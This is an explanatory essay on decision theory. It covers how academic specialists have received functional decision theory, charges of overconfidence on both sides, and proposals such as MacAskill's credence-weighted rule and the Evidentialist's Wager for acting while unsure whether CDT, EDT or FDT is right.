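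Philosophers have discussed Newcomb's problem since 1969, and had debated theories resembling FDT well before 2017. If such theories fail for reasons that only become clear after careful work, specialists are the most likely to have noticed. A newcomer therefore has good reason to take specialists' rejection of these theories seriously, especially before she has examined the arguments.

Alexander's rule gives less support than it seems to. The two critiques that Bentham's Bulldog recommends are a blog post and an online forum essay, not papers in academic journals. MacAskill called himself "not much of a decision theorist" and said his essay was sloppier than he would want a philosophy paper to be. He wrote it because Carl Shulman had suggested finding a quick way to understand the disagreement. Both critiques are serious attempts to engage with FDT, but two informal essays are not a large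 academic literature examining and rejecting the theory. Kocurek's work on counterpossibles is closer to the engagement Alexander had in mind, but it partly defends FDT.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves gave a different reason for the lack of engagement. In a podcast interview, she said that nobody had written up functional and updateless theories as precisely as CDT and EDT, so she could not tell whether they were real competitors or just intriguing ideas. If other academics see them this way, they are silent because they think the theories are unfinished. Someone could think that and still expect a finished version to succeed.

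As Christiano suggested, academics may also be answering a different question from people who want to build agents. One commenter sympathetic to CDT said he would not build AI systems that always followed it, and he didn't think the other CDT supporters he knew would either. Joyce likewise accepts that a follower of CDT would want to become someone who takes one box. A survey about which agents to build might therefore find much less disagreement between academics and LessWrong's readers. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT identifies the rational act, and specialists have thought more than anyone else about which act is rational.

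Specialists' division over Newcomb's problem suggests that they lack a reliable method for settling it. Supporters of FDT sometimes say that this division also leaves specialists with no authority to reject other solutions. But people who disagree about the right answer can agree, with good reason, that a third answer is wrong. Two doctors may disagree about which of two diseases a patient has while both correctly ruling out a third. MacAskill's Bomb case is an example, since both CDT and EDT recommend taking Right.

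A reader who has already studied the arguments should not count them again when she learns what experts think. Suppose she lowers her confidence in FDT from 50% to 20% because of Bomb. If she then learns that MacAskill rejects FDT because of Bomb, she has little reason to lower it further, unless she thinks he may have noticed something she missed. Expert opinion is therefore much more useful to people who cannot evaluate the arguments than to those who can.

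### Shlegeris's doubts about philosophers

Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, explained in an online question-and-answer session why the academic criticism hadn't persuaded him. He thought that he understood Schwarz's and MacAskill's objections, but that they didn't seem to understand some of the motivations for FDT. He also thought academic philosophers tend to be ineffective at answering the philosophical questions he cares about. His main example was ethics, where he thought the effective altruism community had achieved far more than its size would suggest.

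He still thought that Schwarz was probably right that the paper neglected earlier work, and he said that disagreeing with the most obvious experts is always tricky.

The commenter sympathetic to CDT replied that most academic decision theorists aren't trying to answer Shlegeris's question of how to write down a decision theory that would have good outcomes if an intelligent agent used it. If so, their failure to answer it is little evidence of incompetence. The commenter added that philosophers understandably judged Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as an exploration of normative principles, since Yudkowsky and Soares had described it that way.

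A defender of FDT disagreed that the questions were separate. He thought that what makes a decision good is much the same in an AI as in a brain, and that MIRI's research belongs to the same tradition as Greene's success-first approach. But he also said that MIRI wasn't very good at talking to philosophers and had too many other priorities to do it properly. This would explain much of FDT's poor reception without assuming that philosophers are incompetent.

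Shlegeris also said the dispute reminded him of his disagreements with philosophers about functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Others have similarly suggested that the two sides differ over whether people should identify with their algorithms or with their bodies. The 2020 survey provides some evidence against this explanation. Two thirds of the 18 decision theorists who answered a question about personal identity favoured a psychological view, compared with 44% of philosophers in general. Only one of the 12 who answered a question about mind uploading thought that someone whose brain was replaced by a digital copy would die. These samples are tiny, but they don't suggest that decision theorists reject FDT because they identify with their bodies.

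Shlegeris's belief that he understands his opponents better than they understand him is also weak evidence, because they can say the same. Schwarz, for example, thought that a widely admired reply to his commentary on LessWrong had misunderstood his claims. Such a belief would be stronger evidence if each side could state the other's position in a way the other accepted.

### The charge of overconfidence

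Critics say that Yudkowsky and his supporters are far too sure of themselves. In one online exchange, a defender of FDT said that the disagreement was partly about the meaning of words, and that it is reasonable to ask what decision rule an engineer should build into an agent. A critic replied that this may be a good question but is not the one philosophers are arguing about, and that if Yudkowsky claims to have revolutionised decision theory without realising this, it seriously damages his credibility. The defender's point supports the value of Yudkowsky's work, but not his claim to have answered the philosophers' question.

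Schwarz made a related complaint in 2022, after a supporter of FDT told him that his commentary contained major mistakes and that FDT passes every test while other theories do not. He suggested that "hubris" was another reason FDT was not gaining support in academic philosophy, and he wanted supporters to engage with the other side's arguments instead of treating its members as stupid. The commentary on the 2020 survey shows similar confidence when it calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem.

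In Yudkowsky's defence, he does admit problems. He and Soares acknowledged that their theory lacks an account of counterpossibles, and he had already conceded that the tournament with one CDT agent seems to refute a general claim about who ends up richest. Critics of FDT can be overconfident too. Bentham's Bulldog calls it "definitely wrong" while describing CDT as only probably correct.

Overconfidence makes a person's support for a theory less informative, but it does not make the theory false. If someone would defend his own theory 90% of the time whether or not it was true, his defence of it should not change anybody's mind. By the same reasoning, inventors' criticisms of their own theories deserve more attention. Dai invented UDT and had strong reasons to defend it, so his doubts about it count for more than another supporter's certainty, though they do not particularly support CDT.

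## How to act while unsure which decision theory is right

Someone who has weighed the arguments and the experts' opinions may still think that CDT, EDT and FDT each have some chance of being right. Her uncertainty usually doesn't matter, because the theories recommend the same act. But in Newcomb's problem they don't all recommend the same act, and she has to choose before anyone has settled which theory is right.

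### Weighing theories by credence

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that decision theory should take this kind of uncertainty into account. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, his doctoral thesis, had already set out a method. The agent works out what each option is worth under each theory, then averages the results, weighting each theory by her credence in it (how likely she thinks it is to be right):

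Value of A = Σ (credence in theory D) × (expected value of A under D)

Suppose she takes only EDT and CDT seriously, and let c be her credence in EDT. In Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, EDT puts one box ahead by $979,000 and CDT puts both boxes ahead by $1,000. One box therefore has the higher average if

c × $979,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

or if c is above about 0.1%. By this rule, even someone who is 99% sure that CDT is right should take one box.

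The answer depends on how much money is in the boxes. If the opaque box may still contain $1 million and the transparent one contains an amount t, taking one box is better by $980,000 − t under EDT, and taking both is better by t under CDT. She should therefore take one box if c is above t ÷ $980,000.

| In the transparent box | One box ahead under EDT by | Both boxes ahead under CDT by | Credence in EDT that favours one box |
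|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $980,000 | $0 | Anything above zero |
| $1,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | Above 0.1% |
| $10,000 | $970,000 | $10,000 | Above 1% |
| $100,000 | $880,000 | $100,000 | Above 10% |
| $490,000 | $490,000 | $490,000 | Above 50% |
| $980,000 | $0 | $980,000 | None |

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues use the two extreme cases to argue for weighing both theories. If the transparent box is empty, an agent who is 90% confident of CDT can leave it without losing anything by CDT's standard, and may gain a great deal by EDT's. If the transparent box holds $980,000, an agent who is 90% confident of EDT has the same kind of reason to take both boxes. These choices seem obviously sensible, but neither theory alone explains both, because CDT is indifferent in the first case and EDT in the second.

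### Whether people already hedge

MacAskill also thinks that ordinary judgements depend on the stakes. He gives two cases with a perfect predictor. In the first, the opaque box may hold a million doses of a life-saving cure, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Taking the gum seems mad. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds either nothing or another million doses plus the gum. Leaving the transparent box seems just as mad. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box in both cases, and CDT recommends taking both boxes, but someone who hedged between the theories would take one box in the first case and both in the second.

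When MacAskill described the idea online in *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem* (2013), Yudkowsky suspected a simpler explanation, that people can't really imagine a perfect predictor. If there is any realistic chance of error, EDT itself recommends taking the million certain doses, since the only reason not to is a stick of gum. MacAskill answers in his thesis that his judgement stays the same if ten thousand lives replace the gum. In that version, EDT recommends taking one box as long as the predictor errs less than about once in 200 choices. Readers could easily think the predictor is less reliable than that, so the cases are only weak evidence that people hedge. In a study by MacAskill and colleagues, people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT, but the same doubts might explain some of that result.

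If people do hedge, their willingness to take one box is weaker evidence for EDT than it appears. MacAskill used to strongly favour taking one box, but he finds that he leans that way only when the opaque box might hold about twenty times the certain sum. With a perfect predictor, that fits a credence in EDT of around 5%.

A credence of this size would also explain a pair of common judgements that is a problem for both CDT and EDT. In the Psychopath Button case, Paul can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button. He would prefer a world without psychopaths and is almost certain that he isn't one, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. CDT recommends pressing it and EDT recommends not pressing it. Many people agree with EDT here but with CDT in the lesion problem, where CDT recommends smoking. MacAskill estimates that the stakes are about ten times as high for EDT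 as for CDT in his version of the lesion problem, and more than 99 times as high in the button case. On these estimates, anyone whose credence in EDT is between 1% and 9% should smoke but not press the button.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues apply the weighing rule to an agent who wants to help others. In their main example, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure, and the opaque box holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected her to take it alone. Their argument has three premises:

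1. Well-informed people disagree about decision theory, so nobody should be certain of CDT.
2. The universe is probably so large that many other agents reason much as she does and face similar choices. Under EDT, her choice is evidence about theirs, so far more is at stake. Under CDT they make no difference, because she doesn't cause what they do.
3. If much more is at stake under one theory, and her credences in the theories are not too far apart, she should follow the theory with more at stake.

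They conclude that she should generally act as EDT recommends, even if she has much more confidence in CDT.

If we consider only her own choice, taking one box is better by 8.8 lives under EDT, and taking both is better by one life under CDT. If her credence in EDT is 1%, the weighted advantage is 0.99 lives for taking both boxes and 0.088 for taking one. EDT's stakes would have to be 11.25 times larger to reverse this. If her taking one box makes each similar agent just one percentage point more likely to do the same, 1,025 such agents are enough. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

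The wager has no force for someone who cares only about her own winnings, because it depends on the value of what strangers win. Its second premise is also harder to assess than the arithmetic suggests, because some agents may tend to do the opposite of what the decision-maker does. MacAskill and colleagues reply that it would be a striking coincidence if these agents exactly balanced those who tend to choose as she does, and that if they outnumbered them, EDT itself would recommend taking both boxes. That is a fair reply, but with 10¹⁶ agents, correlations far too small for anyone to detect could determine which act EDT recommends, so an agent might accept that the stakes are enormous and still have little idea which choice they favour.

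### Comparing value across theories

Averaging makes sense only if a unit of value under one theory equals a unit under the other. This is a well-known problem for people unsure about morality. If someone is torn between a theory that counts lives saved and one that forbids using people as means, it's unclear how many lives equal one violation.

MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare than moral theories. EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use, so an agent can use the same values with both.

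The shared scale doesn't guarantee that EDT wins, though with many correlated agents it usually will. MacAskill and colleagues use the example of an evil twin to answer the objection that other agents can only add to EDT's stakes. The agent can win $10,000 for certain, or perhaps $20,000, for a good charity. Her twin always chooses as she does, plays for half as much, and gives his winnings to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. His presence reduces the advantage of one-boxing under EDT from $9,600 to $4,800, while two-boxing is still better by $10,000 under CDT.

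### Tiny credences and huge stakes

If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many copies of the agent. The totals are then infinite whatever she does, so she needs some other way to compare her options. One leading proposal is to compare the expected value within larger and larger regions around her. EDT's stakes grow without limit as the regions grow, so any credence in EDT above zero is eventually enough for her to follow EDT. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this proposal sometimes conflicts with the principle that a world is better if some people are better off in it and nobody is worse off.

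Many people distrust reasoning that lets a one-in-a-trillion credence decide everything, which philosophers call fanatical. But Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that people who avoid such reasoning must sometimes let their choices depend on remote events that those choices don't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. MacAskill suggested in 2013 that anyone who limits the influence of huge values in ordinary decisions should apply the same limit when weighing theories. That would block the infinite version of the wager, but perhaps not the finite one, which needs only a 1% credence and about a thousand agents.

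The same trouble arises in XOR blackmail, which doesn't require a vast universe. Once the termite letter arrives, paying is better by $999,000 according to EDT, and refusing is better by $1,000 according to CDT. Under the weighing rule, the agent should therefore pay if her credence in EDT is above 0.1%. This holds even if she thinks this very case shows EDT to be wrong and has cut her credence in it to 1% as a result. Someone who is sure that paying is a mistake has a good reason to distrust the rule.

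### A rule for choosing the rule

The weighing rule also needs a justification, and an agent shouldn't be certain of it either. It has a causal version, which uses her present credences in the theories, and an evidential version, which uses the credences she would have after learning what she chose. The two versions can differ if she treats her own behaviour as evidence about which theory is right. In MacAskill's example, taking one box is worth 2 million lives under either theory, while taking both is worth 1 million under EDT and 3 million under CDT. Her credence in CDT is 49%, so the causal version values taking both at 1.98 million and recommends one box. But if taking both would raise her credence in CDT to 60%, the evidential version values it at 2.2 million and recommends taking both.

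To choose between these versions, she seems to need a third-level rule, then a fourth, and so on. MacAskill replies that the rules will usually agree at some level, and she can stop there. But he also describes an agent, torn between cautious and neutral attitudes to risk, for whom the recommendation flips at every level. He thinks that in such cases there is no fact about which option is most rational. MacAskill and colleagues later called the regress a major challenge and assumed it has some solution.

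Nozick suggested avoiding the regress by treating CDT and EDT as two legitimate principles, each weighted by its force rather than by anyone's confidence in it. This makes his view another decision theory rather than a rule for choosing among them. MacAskill objects that nothing explains why the weights should have one value rather than another. An agent could also be unsure whether Nozick was right, which brings back the original problem.

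### Adding functional and updateless decision theory

Adding FDT to the theories under consideration barely changes some of the calculations. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) note in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that FDT agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem. An agent with credences of 97% in CDT, 2% in FDT and 1% in EDT therefore has 3% credence in theories that recommend one-boxing, about thirty times what she needs to justify taking one box. In the smoking lesion problem, FDT agrees with CDT instead. MacAskill and colleagues say that the wager also works for FDT, since FDT, like EDT, takes into account choices that the agent doesn't cause. However, FDT counts only agents whose choices depend on the same function as hers, so fewer strangers matter than under EDT.

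The results are more surprising where FDT or UDT disagrees with both older theories. Here the stakes under FDT and UDT are the ex ante differences in value between policies, and burning to death in Bomb counts as a loss of $10 million.

| Case | FDT or UDT recommends | CDT and EDT recommend | Credence in FDT or UDT needed to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker in the city | Pay, by $979,010 | Refuse, by $1,000 | 0.1% |
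| Counterfactual mugging | Pay, by $4,950 | Refuse, by $100 | 2% |
| Bomb | Left, by about $100 | Right, by $9,999,900 | 99.999% |

Someone who is 50% confident in FDT would pay the driver and refuse to burn. Many people want this combination, and the rule produces it without appealing to gratitude.

Unfortunately, this depends on a questionable comparison. The figure for Left is an average taken before the agent knows whether there is a bomb, while the figure for Right assumes that she has seen one. Both theories can use the same values without settling how to add these figures together. MacAskill suggests fixing the scale between EDT and CDT by using cases where they agree. Suppose the agent notices a dollar beside the bomb, and the dollar has nothing to do with any prediction. Under every theory, she should pick it up. Under CDT, doing so is worth $1. Averaged before she knows whether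 there is a bomb, it is worth only 10⁻²⁴ of a dollar to someone who would take Left, because she almost never sees one. If she sets the scale so that the dollar counts equally under both theories, FDT's stakes grow by a factor of 10²⁴, and even a minute credence in FDT favours Left. Neither way of setting the scale is obviously right. MacAskill thought in 2013 that there was probably an updateless version of the weighing rule, but he hadn't worked it out.

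FDT also can't be included in the average where it gives no verdict. Let d be the amount by which her function's output would change the probability of the million. Averaging then favours taking one box when her credence in FDT is above 0.001 ÷ d, which is 1% if d is 0.1 and about 0.1% if d is 0.9. A vague d therefore does little harm, but if there is no fact about d, the average can't be calculated. MacAskill discusses the same difficulty in ethics. If someone gives a 1% credence to a theory on which no outcomes are comparable, averaging seems to leave her unable to say whether saving a billion people is better than letting them die. He proposes asking first which options each theory permits. A theory that can't compare her options permits all of them, so the choice depends on the other theories.

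The remedy works well in his example but less well for an unfinished theory. If FDT has no verdict about a driver who merely reads faces, the hitchhiker's choice depends only on CDT and EDT, and she refuses to pay. Yet she might be fairly confident that a finished version of FDT would recommend paying. She could then divide her credence among possible finished versions, as she could among versions of UDT with different priors, but her decision would depend partly on guesses about theories that nobody has written down.

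### Following one theory, or letting them bargain

The simplest alternative is for the agent to follow whichever theory she thinks likeliest. She then never has to compare values across theories, and a theory she finds very unlikely can't determine her choice. But this approach ignores the stakes. Suppose she slightly favours CDT and the transparent box in Newcomb's problem is empty. CDT ranks taking one box and taking both equally, so she may do either, even though taking one is worth $980,000 more according to EDT. Her choice can also depend on how she counts theories. With credences of 40% in CDT, 30% in EDT and 30% in FDT, she takes both boxes in the standard problem, even though she thinks taking one is more likely to be right.

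Bargaining between theories might avoid both problems. In Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, each theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate over what she should do. Yudkowsky asked MacAskill how his proposal differed from this model. MacAskill saw no need for a parliament between EDT and CDT, because their values are easy to compare. A parliament looks more useful once updateless theories are included.

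Suppose the agent faces both cases about cures and gum at once. EDT's delegates could agree to take both boxes in the case where they stand to lose only gum, if CDT's delegates agree to take one box in the case where they stand to lose only gum. Each side gets its way where a million lives are at stake, and nobody has to compare one theory's values with the other's. In a single Newcomb's problem, however, the delegates have much less to trade, and the result depends on what happens if they can't agree.

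### Waiting

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, Carlsmith suggests keeping humanity's options open and leaving the hardest questions to later generations, who may be wiser and better informed. He worries that people who overestimate their understanding will try to commit everyone to one vision of the future.

MacAskill and colleagues use an example to show why an agent should take her uncertainty about decision theory into account. In it, a $5 book arrives from the year 10,000, explaining the correct decision theory so clearly that every reader is convinced. If up to ten lives depend on her choice of boxes, an agent would be reckless not to read the book first, even though it would be a waste of money if she were already sure which theory was correct.

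How long to wait before acting depends on how much further thought would help. Suppose someone faces a one-time choice that is worth 100 if she follows the right theory and nothing otherwise, and she is 60% confident in her present view. If waiting would raise her chance of being right to 80%, she should wait as long as the risk of losing the opportunity is below 25%. If waiting would raise it only to 62%, she should wait only if that risk is below about 3%. The smaller improvement may be more realistic, given the long deadlock over Newcomb's problem.

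Putting off the choice between decision theories can affect the outcome, because a predictor can respond to how someone is disposed to act in the meantime. In Newcomb's problem, someone who hasn't decided how many boxes to take still has some disposition, and the predictor can fill the opaque box accordingly. Delay can also remove good options. In Parfit's hitchhiker, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend that the hitchhiker sign a binding contract to pay, if one is available before the driver reads her face. She can sign it without knowing which theory is right, and she will die if she stays in the desert until she knows.

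Commitments never to give in to threats are harder to decide on, because in a commitment race an agent who pauses to think may lose to one who doesn't. Carlsmith concedes that his approach is "not perfectly safe". An agent could commit early but stay open-minded. This would let her correct some mistakes later, but it would also make her easier to exploit.
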